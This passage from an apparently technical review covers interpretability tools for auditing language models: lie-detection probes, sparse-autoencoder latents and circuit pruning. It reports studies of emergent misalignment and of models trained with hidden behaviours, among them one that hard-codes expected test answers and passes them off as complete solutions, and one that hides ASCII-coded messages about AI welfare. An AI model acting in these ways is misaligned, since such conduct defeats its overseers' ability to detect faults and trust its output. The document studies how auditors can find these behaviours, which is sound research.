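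Two probes may transfer well even if the cosine similarity between their directions is near zero, as it was for the concept vectors from two photograph collections. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the similarity by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0. But if the two activations always rise and fall together by the same amount, the weighted similarity is 1, and the two probes rank every text identically. Weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary similarity. However, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, point out that when the second probe is nearly perfect on the test data, the weighted similarity is close to a direct measure of how well the first probe separates that data, so it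 may describe transfer more than explain it.

### Eight published probes on the same tests

Properties other than compliance can also coincide with truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) compared eight published probes that differ mainly in their training texts. Three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, both as ordinary assistants and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A role-played answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as an ordinary assistant.

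In the easier version of the test, true answers follow the assistant's prompt and false answers follow the persona's prompt, so a probe can succeed just by recognizing the prompt. In the harder version, both true and false answers follow the persona's prompt.

Three further tests each set truth against one other property. In the likelihood test, a game earlier in the conversation has rewarded false answers, so another false answer is more probable than a true one. In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the model is free to disagree with her. In the compliance test, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer "(13)" breaks this rule, while the wrong answer "[11]" follows it.

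The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. It has nine rows for the eight published probes because one appears in two versions.

| Texts that trained the probe | Own prompt | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
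| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
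| "Yes" or "no" to being a helpful AI | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe with crossed examples | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every published probe failed at least one test. On the compliance test, all but one scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the correct one. The exception scored 0.956, but it got everything backward on the belief test. Its developers had reversed its direction because that had worked better in their experiments.

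The probes in the table differ in more than their training texts, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the texts. The two probes trained on instructions use almost the same texts but differ in layer and fitting method, and they scored 0.824 and 0.438 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The score also depends on where the probe reads the activations. For the plain statements, it rose from 0.607 to 0.898 when the activations were read at the end of the model's turn instead of at the last word of the statement.

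The new probe provides better evidence. Its training data adds crossed examples to the statements in chat form, with an instruction that tells the model to answer "No" when the correct answer is "Yes", or the reverse. The data includes both answers and labels them by factual correctness. With the same topics and reading position as before, the score rose from 0.885 to 0.975 on the persona test and from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test. The improvement on the persona test is more persuasive, because the crossed examples train the probe for exactly what the compliance test measures.

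Passing the three tests doesn't guarantee that a probe works. On the newer model Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on all three but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The probe must be responding to some other property, which nobody has identified.

A probe that follows the persona's beliefs may still correctly measure whether an answer fits the role the model is playing. The researchers chose the assistant's beliefs as their standard because a false answer can harm users regardless of why the model gives it.

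### Why more facts barely help

Natarajan and colleagues measured which choices matter most for probes trained on pairs of instructions. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, sets of facts, layers and token positions. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores and the set of facts for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. This fits Ying and colleagues' results, where probes did slightly worse when the topic changed but much worse when what counted as a lie changed.

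A probe trained on the standard instruction pair, honest person versus deceptive person, scored only 0.374 on a dataset in which the model is under pressure to contradict facts it has learned. In one case, the model played a spokesperson for Boeing and gave a truthful answer that made the company look bad, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Training the probe on a pair of instructions about lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697.

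Across ten datasets, the standard pair averaged 0.689. A single pair that Natarajan and colleagues selected on separate examples averaged 0.721, and the best pair for each dataset averaged 0.797. The last figure is too high because they chose each best pair using the same data they scored it on. When they split each dataset in half, the best pair on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching the instructions to the expected kind of lie therefore seems to help, but by less than the difference between 0.689 and 0.797.

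They interpret the results as showing that these probes detect an intent to deceive. But Jayabahu reports a control experiment in which probes could still tell honest from deceptive instructions when the model's reply stated no answer, and so could not be a lie. A probe like this may instead detect only that someone asked for deception.

### Directions from role-play

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to avoid the coincidences of any one dataset by starting from roles instead of labelled lies. They had a model play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average of the honest roles from the average of the deceptive ones to get a direction for deception. They also found the three directions along which the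 roles differed most, and trained probes using only each text's coordinates along those directions.

On Llama 3.2-3B, these probes transferred between datasets better than ordinary probes in most cases, but sometimes did worse when the training and test texts came from the same dataset. This trade-off is reasonable because a probe with only three numbers is less able to fit coincidences but also has less information.

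However, someone still has to choose the roles. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the direction for Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on a dataset in which the model denies knowing something it has been shown to know. The AUROC at layer 20 was 0.148. The original deceptive roles all lied by controlling what they disclosed, whereas nearly all the lies in this dataset were versions of "I don't know". Adding four roles that deny knowledge and six honest ones raised the AUROC at layer 20 to 0.882, and the AUROC at the middle layer was then 0.912.

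This looks like a success, but wording explains most of it. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial, without looking at any activations, has an AUROC of

(1 + 125/139 − 135/2000) / 2 = 0.916

Al Zami and colleagues then looked only at replies that read "I do not know the answer." The new direction scored 0.721, below the 0.733 that a random direction would need to exceed to count as unusually good, so it had no demonstrable advantage over random directions.

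Transfer between datasets improved on three of four models. On Llama, the new direction averaged 0.916, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. But on Qwen, it did worse than ordinary probes, with 0.453 against 0.559. More varied role-play questions didn't help. On Llama, a direction built from all 150 questions averaged 0.881, while the best single group of questions gave 0.911. The larger set did worse on the denial dataset, mostly because of questions that an honest role answers with "I don't know".

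### What to choose

The most useful step is to list the properties that might coincide with truth, such as compliance, likelihood, wording and length, and to include texts in which each property doesn't coincide with truth. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) do this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* by adding the word "True" or "False" after a model's answer. They label each text by whether the added word fits the answer. Correct and wrong answers each appear equally often with "True" and "False", so neither the answer's length nor the added word predicts the label.

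They trained small non-linear probes on one set of trivia questions for three models. Probes with ordinary labels did better on that set for two of the models, but probes with crossed labels did better in five of six comparisons on two other question sets. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ordinary probe scored 0.752 on the training set's own test questions and the crossed-label probe scored 0.687, but on one of the new sets the ordinary probe scored 0.694 and the crossed-label probe 0.710. Choosing between them by the first result would therefore have selected the probe that transferred worse. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Even the crossed-label probes were not strong on the new sets, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.74.

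The training texts should also cover several domains. A few situations in which the model has different reasons to say something false are more useful than ten topics with the same instruction. It makes sense to keep one whole situation out of training and test the probe on it, because new texts from the training situations contain the same coincidental correlations. Crossed examples need labelled false answers from each situation, and for some situations no such answers are available.

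Whoever publishes a probe should then state the population it may be used on, including the exact model, since further training can change what transfers. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on facts, fiction, logic and definitions scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version.

The statement should also give the cutoff for flagging an answer and the texts used to set it. One of Al Zami and colleagues' probes ranked the false denials well (AUROC 0.936), but it caught none of the 139 lies at a cutoff that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. For the new probe in the comparison of published probes, an accurate statement would cover one-sentence answers to yes-or-no questions in single-turn chats with three named models, where a system prompt sets the role. It would include the caveat that nobody has tested the probe on roles that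 a model drifts into over a long conversation.

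## Choosing which latents of a language model to inspect

A researcher has to know what a probe should detect before training it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so auditors also use it to look for behavior that nobody has defined yet, but it can have too many latents to inspect them all. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI worked with dictionaries of about two million latents and tested only the top 100. Which latents an auditor sees therefore depends on the rule that ranks them.

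### Four ways to find a latent

An auditor can rank latents by how strongly they activate, by how much their activation differs between two models or two kinds of text, or by their estimated effect on the output. The auditor can also search the latents' labels for a keyword.

Suppose a lender's chatbot sent a 62-year-old applicant a rude refusal, and the auditor has time to examine only one of four latents. The auditor can compare the chatbot with an earlier version.

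| Label | Activation | Difference from the earlier version | Estimated effect on the rude reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan paperwork | 40 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Bulleted lists | 12 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Impatience | 5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Ages and birthdays | 3 | 0 | 0.0 |

Choosing the latent with the strongest activation leads to "loan paperwork", choosing the one with the largest difference leads to "bulleted lists", and choosing the one with the largest effect leads to "impatience". Searching for "age" turns up "ages and birthdays".

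Strong activation mostly reflects what a text is about. In a conversation about loans, latents for loans will top the list whether or not the chatbot misbehaves. Comparing the model with an earlier version removes what the two have in common, but retraining also changes things unrelated to the behavior, such as formatting. The comparison can also miss a latent that is equally active in both versions if the later layers now use it differently. A keyword search is quick, but it only finds labels that contain words the auditor thought to search for.

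### OpenAI's comparison of two rules

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared ranking latents by effect with ranking them by difference. Their first model had received extra training on inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of completions, each with one misaligned and one acceptable response to the same prompt.

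A latent's effect can be defined as how much less probable a completion would become without it. If a is the activations at one token of the prompt and d is the latent's direction in the decoder, the amount of the latent at that token is roughly a·d. Mean ablation replaces this amount with ā·d, where ā is the average activations over a large set of prompts. This replacement value plays the same role as a baseline does for an input. The effect is the resulting rise in the log-loss L, which is high when the model finds the completion improbable.

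Two million replacements would take two million runs of the model, so they estimate the effect from the gradient g of L:

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Suppose the log-loss L falls by 0.3 for each unit of the latent, so g·d is −0.3. If the latent's activation is 2.5 on this prompt and 0.5 on average, then δ = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and replacing the latent with its average would raise L by about 0.6. Another latent might have a much steeper slope of −2, so that increasing it would make the completion more probable. But if its activation on this prompt were only average, its δ would be zero, because it would have added nothing to the completion's probability beyond its usual effect.

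They average δ over the tokens of the prompt, then subtract the score for the acceptable completion from the score for the misaligned one. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the slopes differ. If the slope for the acceptable completion is +0.1, its δ is −0.2, and the difference is 0.8. They then average the differences over all the pairs.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between a·d and ā·d, so it is inaccurate where the loss has levelled off. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention integrated gradients as a remedy but use the simple formula.

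They took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they also took the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. They tested both lists by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model writes. They subtracted each latent in the misaligned model, added it in the well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. In both tests, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the amount of misbehavior, and the average change was larger. Using 148 pairs of completions, they got the same result with a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

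Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not find this surprising, since attribution estimates the effect that steering then measures. The attribution rule also used more information, because its completions were already sorted into good and bad. An auditor who doesn't yet know what a model does wrong can't sort completions this way but may still have an earlier model to compare it with, so the difference rule remains useful for a first search.

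### A latent's label and its effect

The same latent ranked first by attribution for both models. When added to a well-behaved model, it also had the strongest effect of all the latents tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement of users' beliefs by 40%.

GPT-5 described the texts that most strongly activated this latent as long political arguments and emotionally charged public commentary. It described what the model wrote when steered with the latent as provocative and aggressive, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named the latent "provocative". An auditor who searched labels based on activating texts for "misaligned" or "flattery" would have missed this latent, which was the most influential in the study.

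Automatic labels usually describe what activates a latent, since they come from the texts that activate it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) explain in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that the standard check is whether a language model can use the label to predict where the latent activates in other texts. This procedure doesn't measure the latent's effect on the output. Ronge and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which part of a model represents a concept only if it activates on examples of the concept and changing it alters the concept's role in the output.

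Experiments on Llama 3.1 reproduced basic steering, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. One failed steering test is therefore weak evidence that a latent has no effect.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores latents separately on how well they capture patterns in the input and how clearly they affect the output. Few latents scored high on both. Discarding those with low output scores made steering two to three times better. A latent with a clear label may therefore be a poor candidate for the cause of a behavior.

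Latents chosen for their expected effect may still have only a small effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) chose latents by a coefficient that should predict the effect of an intervention. Steering with them changed the probability of the model's answer by a median of 0.02% to 0.09%. The size of the change depends on the steering strength, so an auditor should report both and compare the change with the effect of random latents, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did.

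### Latents that seem to track reasoning

Researchers also use the difference rule to find latents involved in reasoning. They often compare step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and keep the latents whose activations differ most. But step-by-step solutions also contain many stock phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break down", so the selected latents may respond to these phrases rather than to reasoning. A truth probe has the same weakness when it is trained on texts where truth coincides with something else.

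Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six open models. For each combination, they selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in average activation, measured in standard deviations. They then took a few of the words that most activated each latent, such as three single words or one three-word phrase, and inserted them into ordinary text.

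In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active. These figures include small increases and are based on each latent's strongest response to several ways of inserting the words. For increases of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range for the three main models is 23% to 66%.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 latents that had not reacted to the inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess which pattern activated each latent, write ordinary text with that pattern, and paraphrase the reasoning texts that had activated the latent most. A counterexample was either an ordinary text that produced more than half of the latent's highest activation on reasoning text, or a paraphrase that produced less than 5% of that maximum. By these criteria, none of the 248 latents tracked reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to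 formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

The second test is very strict. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that someone can always find an input on which an explanation fails, and here a language model had up to ten rounds to find one. Since no latent passed, we can't tell whether a latent that did track reasoning would pass. The word-insertion test is more persuasive because it shows that a few words are often enough to activate a latent. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by differences in activation, and say that reasoning may be spread over many latents.

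They suggest that the sparsity penalty favors telltale words. Suppose a cue such as "wait" has strength 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning has the same total strength spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 in each. With the training objective given earlier and λ = 0.3, the best value for each latent is its original strength minus 0.15, or zero if that would be negative. The cue keeps 0.85 of its strength and the rest of the reasoning disappears. The example assumes a perfect dictionary, so these reductions come only from the penalty.

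They also steered one model with each of its top three latents. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of these latents clearly affected the output, but that doesn't show that they are reasoning latents, since steering strongly along any one of many other directions could also make a model's answers worse.

### Dictionaries with random parts

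A ranking rule can only select from the latents in the dictionary, and a dictionary can look good without matching the model's structure. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with three partly random controls. The first control froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values. The second froze the encoder's directions instead, which largely fixes what each latent responds to. The third let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or above.

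The controls scored close to the trained versions on standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well labels predict activation, 0.69 against 0.72 on how well a single latent identifies a topic, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact without disturbing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests can't establish that a dictionary is meaningful. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

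The closest matches came mostly from the third control, which is the least random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Unrelated directions have similarities near zero, so this control could still learn a lot. The other two controls did noticeably worse. With one common design, the fully trained version reproduced 85% of the variation in the activations, compared with 58% for the version with a fixed decoder and 60% for the one with a fixed encoder. Only about 30% of the latents with a fixed encoder had labels that scored above 0.7.

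Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and many rare. Three of four dictionary designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. If dictionaries for real models have the same weakness, a rare behavior may have no latent for any ranking rule to find.

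### Another training run gives another dictionary

The contents of a dictionary also depend on the random seed. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, measured this by pairing the latents of two dictionaries so that their total similarity was as high as possible, then averaging over the pairs. For dictionaries A and B with n latents each, the score is

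(1/n) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

where the sum runs over the pairs and the maximum over all one-to-one pairings. TopK dictionaries, which allow a fixed number of active latents per token, scored about 0.80 on the small language model Pythia-160M. This figure is favorable, because Song and colleagues selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency. They cite earlier work in which the overlap between runs was as low as 30% for the standard design.

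Rare latents recurred less reliably. Those that activated between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. The labels of paired latents also varied, and a language model rated their similarity at 8.3 out of 10 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for the pairs with the least similar.

A latent that does not recur in another run may still be correct. In an artificial test with twice as many latents as true directions, the dictionaries matched the true directions with a score of 0.95 but matched each other with a score of only 0.77. Several latents can fit the same true direction, and different runs may learn different ones.

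The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared smaller training runs with a reference run on 500 million tokens. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity above 0.7 to those of the same latent in the reference dictionary.

| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK design | Shared latents, standard design |
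|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality was close to the reference run's even with smaller amounts of data, so an auditor couldn't have used it to tell how few latents matched. In one moderately similar pair of latents, the one from the smaller dictionary was labeled as relating to cancer and other medical topics, and the other as relating to mathematical expressions and code.

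In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the paired latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be an unlikely coincidence among thousands of latents, so both runs probably started from the same random values. Runs with different seeds might agree even less. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever researchers draw conclusions from individual latents.

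### Ways to make dictionaries comparable

Song and colleagues want researchers to publish a consistency score with every dictionary, ideally broken down by how often the latents activate. An auditor could then see whether the rare latents on a list deserve less trust.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, even with the same dictionary of directions, two encoders that reconstruct equally well can activate different latents for the same input. They measured the overlap between runs as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. For TopK on Pythia-160M, with 40 active latents per token, the overlap was 0.40, or about 23 shared latents. A list of the most active latents could therefore change considerably from one run to the next.

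Nelson and colleagues raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 latents in common, by allowing negative activations, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. On an image model, the same change made almost no difference (0.519 to 0.524). A more powerful encoder gave an overlap of 0.997 on artificial data but only 0.375 on Pythia-160M, slightly worse than the original TopK design. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is in the training, not the encoder's design.

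In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one main dictionary on four reference models, label its latents once, and reuse it for each new model by fitting only a linear decoder. A second dictionary covers what the first fails to reconstruct, so an auditor can quickly find what is unusual about the new model.

To test this, they planted hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six runs, a latent for the planted objective ranked first in the second dictionary. For Mistral, they also trained one dictionary for that model alone and another for a pair of models, but no latent for the objective ranked first in either.

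The second dictionary can only show what is unusual relative to the reference models, so it may miss a fault that those models share with the new one. It also holds much more than anomalies. The first dictionary left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's, and most of this is probably ordinary material that the reference models don't capture well.

### Filtering latents before an auditor sees them

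In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents help an auditor find a problem. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it usually would not admit to. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool.

To provide a list of latents, one of these tools recorded the target's activations on 50 fixed prompts and kept the 50 most active latents at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed latents with low-level or syntactic labels and scored how well the remaining latents at each token fitted a common theme. If the score was below 0.4, the tool dropped all the latents at that token.

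The list of latents helped little on any type of target. It did help with some models that were skeptical of AI regulation. The agent found that behavior in 8 of 16 runs with the list and 1 of 16 without it. But three other tools raised this to 14 or 15 runs, and two of them didn't use the model's activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why useful evidence from tools may not lead to a correct answer. Agents may hardly use a tool, noisy results may distract them from questions that would have worked, and they may fail to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. In their example of the third reason, a target model hard-coded the expected answers to programming tests and presented them as complete solutions. The list of latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and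 missed the behavior. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same list.

Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the latents because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agents. But the filters use the latents' labels and ignore their effects, so they can remove important latents. One of the 14 behaviors is to hide messages about AI welfare in the output as ASCII codes, which represent letters as numbers. A latent for strings of numbers could be the best clue to this behavior, yet the first filter might discard it as low-level. The latent might not even reach the filter, because the behavior appears only when the context suggests that the model is generating synthetic data, and the 50 fixed prompts may not create that context. The second filter also removes a relevant latent if the other latents at the same token have no common theme.

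The cutoff of 0.4 was chosen because it gave the best evidence of six known behaviors across 12 of the target models. It may work less well for other behaviors. An auditor can check this by reading a random sample of the discarded latents, or by steering with some of them to see whether any has a strong effect.

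## Choosing how much of a circuit to keep

Inspecting latents one at a time doesn't show how they work together. A circuit can show this, but researchers have to cut it from a graph that is too large to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.

### Scoring, averaging and cutting

Most methods start by scoring each connection, or edge, on pairs of prompts. To study grammar, a researcher might pair "The book on the table" with "The books on the table". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces the value that passes along one edge with its value from the second prompt. The edge's score is how far this lowers the model's preference for a singular verb. The researcher averages each edge's scores over many pairs and keeps the edges whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value.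 An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it doesn't require averaging, but it still requires a threshold.

Suppose the loan model is a neural network, and the graph for one refused applicant has five edges.

| Edge | Score | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt → "heavy debt" latent | 0.50 | keep | keep |
| "Heavy debt" latent → refusal | 0.45 | keep | keep |
| "Near retirement" latent → refusal | 0.25 | drop | keep |
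| Age → "near retirement" latent | 0.20 | drop | keep |
| Age → "heavy debt" latent | 0.10 | drop | drop |

With a threshold of 0.30, the auditor would report that the model refused the applicant because of debt, and with 0.15, that age counted too. A threshold of 0.22 would keep the edge from the "near retirement" latent to the refusal but drop the edge from age to that latent, leaving it with no input. Some methods, including the one used by Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, then remove such latents, so age would again be missing from the circuit.

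Software for attribution graphs often sets the threshold as a share of the total influence. In *DifFRACT*, a study of image generators by Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), the default is to keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 80% of the influence on the target, then the edges that cover 98% of what remains. Small changes to a threshold can greatly change the size of a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), moving the threshold one step up or down the scale made the circuits grow or shrink by a factor of two to three.

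### Edges that survive many thresholds

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes the same attribution graph with many threshold settings and counts how often each edge survives. With B settings, the inclusion frequency of edge e is

s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B

Edges with a frequency of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh treats edges with a frequency from 0.5 up to 1 as possible alternatives worth reporting, and those below 0.5 as noise. The whole procedure adds about 0.2 seconds once the graph exists.

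The settings must not be nested, meaning that no setting's circuit should contain another's. The two thresholds in the loan example are nested, because the four-edge circuit contains the two-edge one. The edges that survive both thresholds are the two-edge circuit, so the second threshold adds no information. With three nested settings, Parekh found that the consensus was identical to one setting's circuit for all 50 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and all 20 on Llama-3.2-1B.

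Parekh avoids nesting by using separate thresholds for latents and edges, and loosening one while tightening the other. One setting might keep 60% of the influence among latents and 99% among edges, while another might keep 90% and 95%. With nine settings, the consensus matched the circuit from a single setting for only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

Across pairs of settings, the overlap (edges in both circuits divided by edges in either) averaged 0.33 on Gemma and 0.35 on Llama. Two circuits of equal size with this much overlap share about half of their edges. But Parekh chose the settings to differ, so these figures don't estimate how much two independent analysts would disagree.

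The consensus circuit was about 40 times smaller than the union of the circuits from all settings. With nine settings, it kept 81% of the graph's total edge weight on Gemma and 89% on Llama. However, the paper's edge counts for this ratio (625 edges, or 2.5% of the union) come from the nested settings, where the consensus is just the strictest circuit. Crossing the thresholds may therefore explain little of the reduction in size.

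To test whether the consensus circuit affects the output, Parekh took pairs of prompts with different answers and copied the activations of the circuit's parts from one prompt into the other. Over 20 prompts, this moved the output toward the first prompt's answer by an average of 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random parts, so the circuit does affect the output. Copying every part in the union moved it by 34.2. Copying parts with about the same influence in the graph as those in the consensus moved it by only 1.6, less than random parts did, so influence in the graph may be a poor guide to a part's real effect.

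Parekh tested only models with one to two billion parameters, on short factual prompts about topics such as capitals and arithmetic. An edge's frequency also depends on the chosen family of settings. All the settings prune the same graph, so a wrong score in that graph can persist across all of them.

### Different prompts give different circuits

Edge scores also depend on the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. An edge's score still varied between prompts, often with a standard deviation of about half the edge's average score. Better measurement can't remove this variation, because the edge matters more for some prompts than for others. Exact calculation is slow, so researchers usually estimate the scores from gradients. Estimation added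 noise, and the standard deviation then often exceeded the average.

Suppose an edge has a true average of 0.22 and the threshold is 0.21. If a researcher averages over 100 prompts and the standard deviation across prompts is half the true average, the measured average will fall below the threshold about 18% of the time. If the standard deviation equals the true average, this will happen about 32% of the time. In a graph with thousands of edges, many lie this close to the threshold.

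Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and found a circuit for each sample. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. It was 0.790 when they used new prompts from the same source, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts, which they did for only two of the tasks.

The researcher's settings could matter even more. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task about comparing years, two versions of one scoring method gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges. The circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. They disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so accuracy was little reason to prefer either. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

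Wu and colleagues reduce the noise that comes from estimating the scores. The standard method, EAP-IG, moves from the altered prompt to the original in K small steps and records the gradient g at each step. If a is the activation on an edge, the score is

(a_K − a₀)/K × Σ gₖ

This treats the activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step. Their method, CEAP, uses the actual changes:

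Σ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second, while the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. The edge changes the output by 1.8. CEAP gives this score, but EAP-IG gives 1.

CEAP was tested by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits in pairs. Overall, these circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, and they matched the model's behavior about equally well.

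Even with better scoring, circuits still differ between prompt templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for different words. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 grammar prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

An average over templates can therefore fail to describe any of them. Suppose edge A scores 0.40 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, edge B scores 0 on the first half and 0.40 on the rest, and edge C scores 0.25 on all of them. The averages are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, so a threshold of 0.22 keeps only C, even though C is not the most important edge on any prompt.

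Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since anyone can invent new templates. In one case, they tried to use a circuit from one prompt to make the model favor plural verbs on another, but the model favored singular verbs instead. Models trained to use fewer connections didn't clearly solve the problem. Their circuits overlapped more between templates, but on one task this overlap was no greater than the overlap between circuits for entirely different tasks.

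An auditor can't simply add edges until the circuit matches the model on a given prompt, either. Wu and colleagues measure a circuit's error as

|Q_circuit − Q_model| / |Q_model|

where Q is the change in the output between the two prompts of a pair. On one prompt, the error was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. They attribute such extreme values mainly to a Q_model close to zero, which makes even small differences look enormous.

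Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to drop the parts that depend on a few prompts. They repeatedly delete each prompt with probability p, find a circuit from the remaining prompts, and keep a part only if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits. If it is neither in nor out often enough, they leave it undecided. The decisions they do make are guaranteed, with high statistical confidence, to survive any r additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where r is

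log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. This protects against a few odd examples, but not against a switch to a new template, which replaces every prompt.

### Latents just below the cutoff

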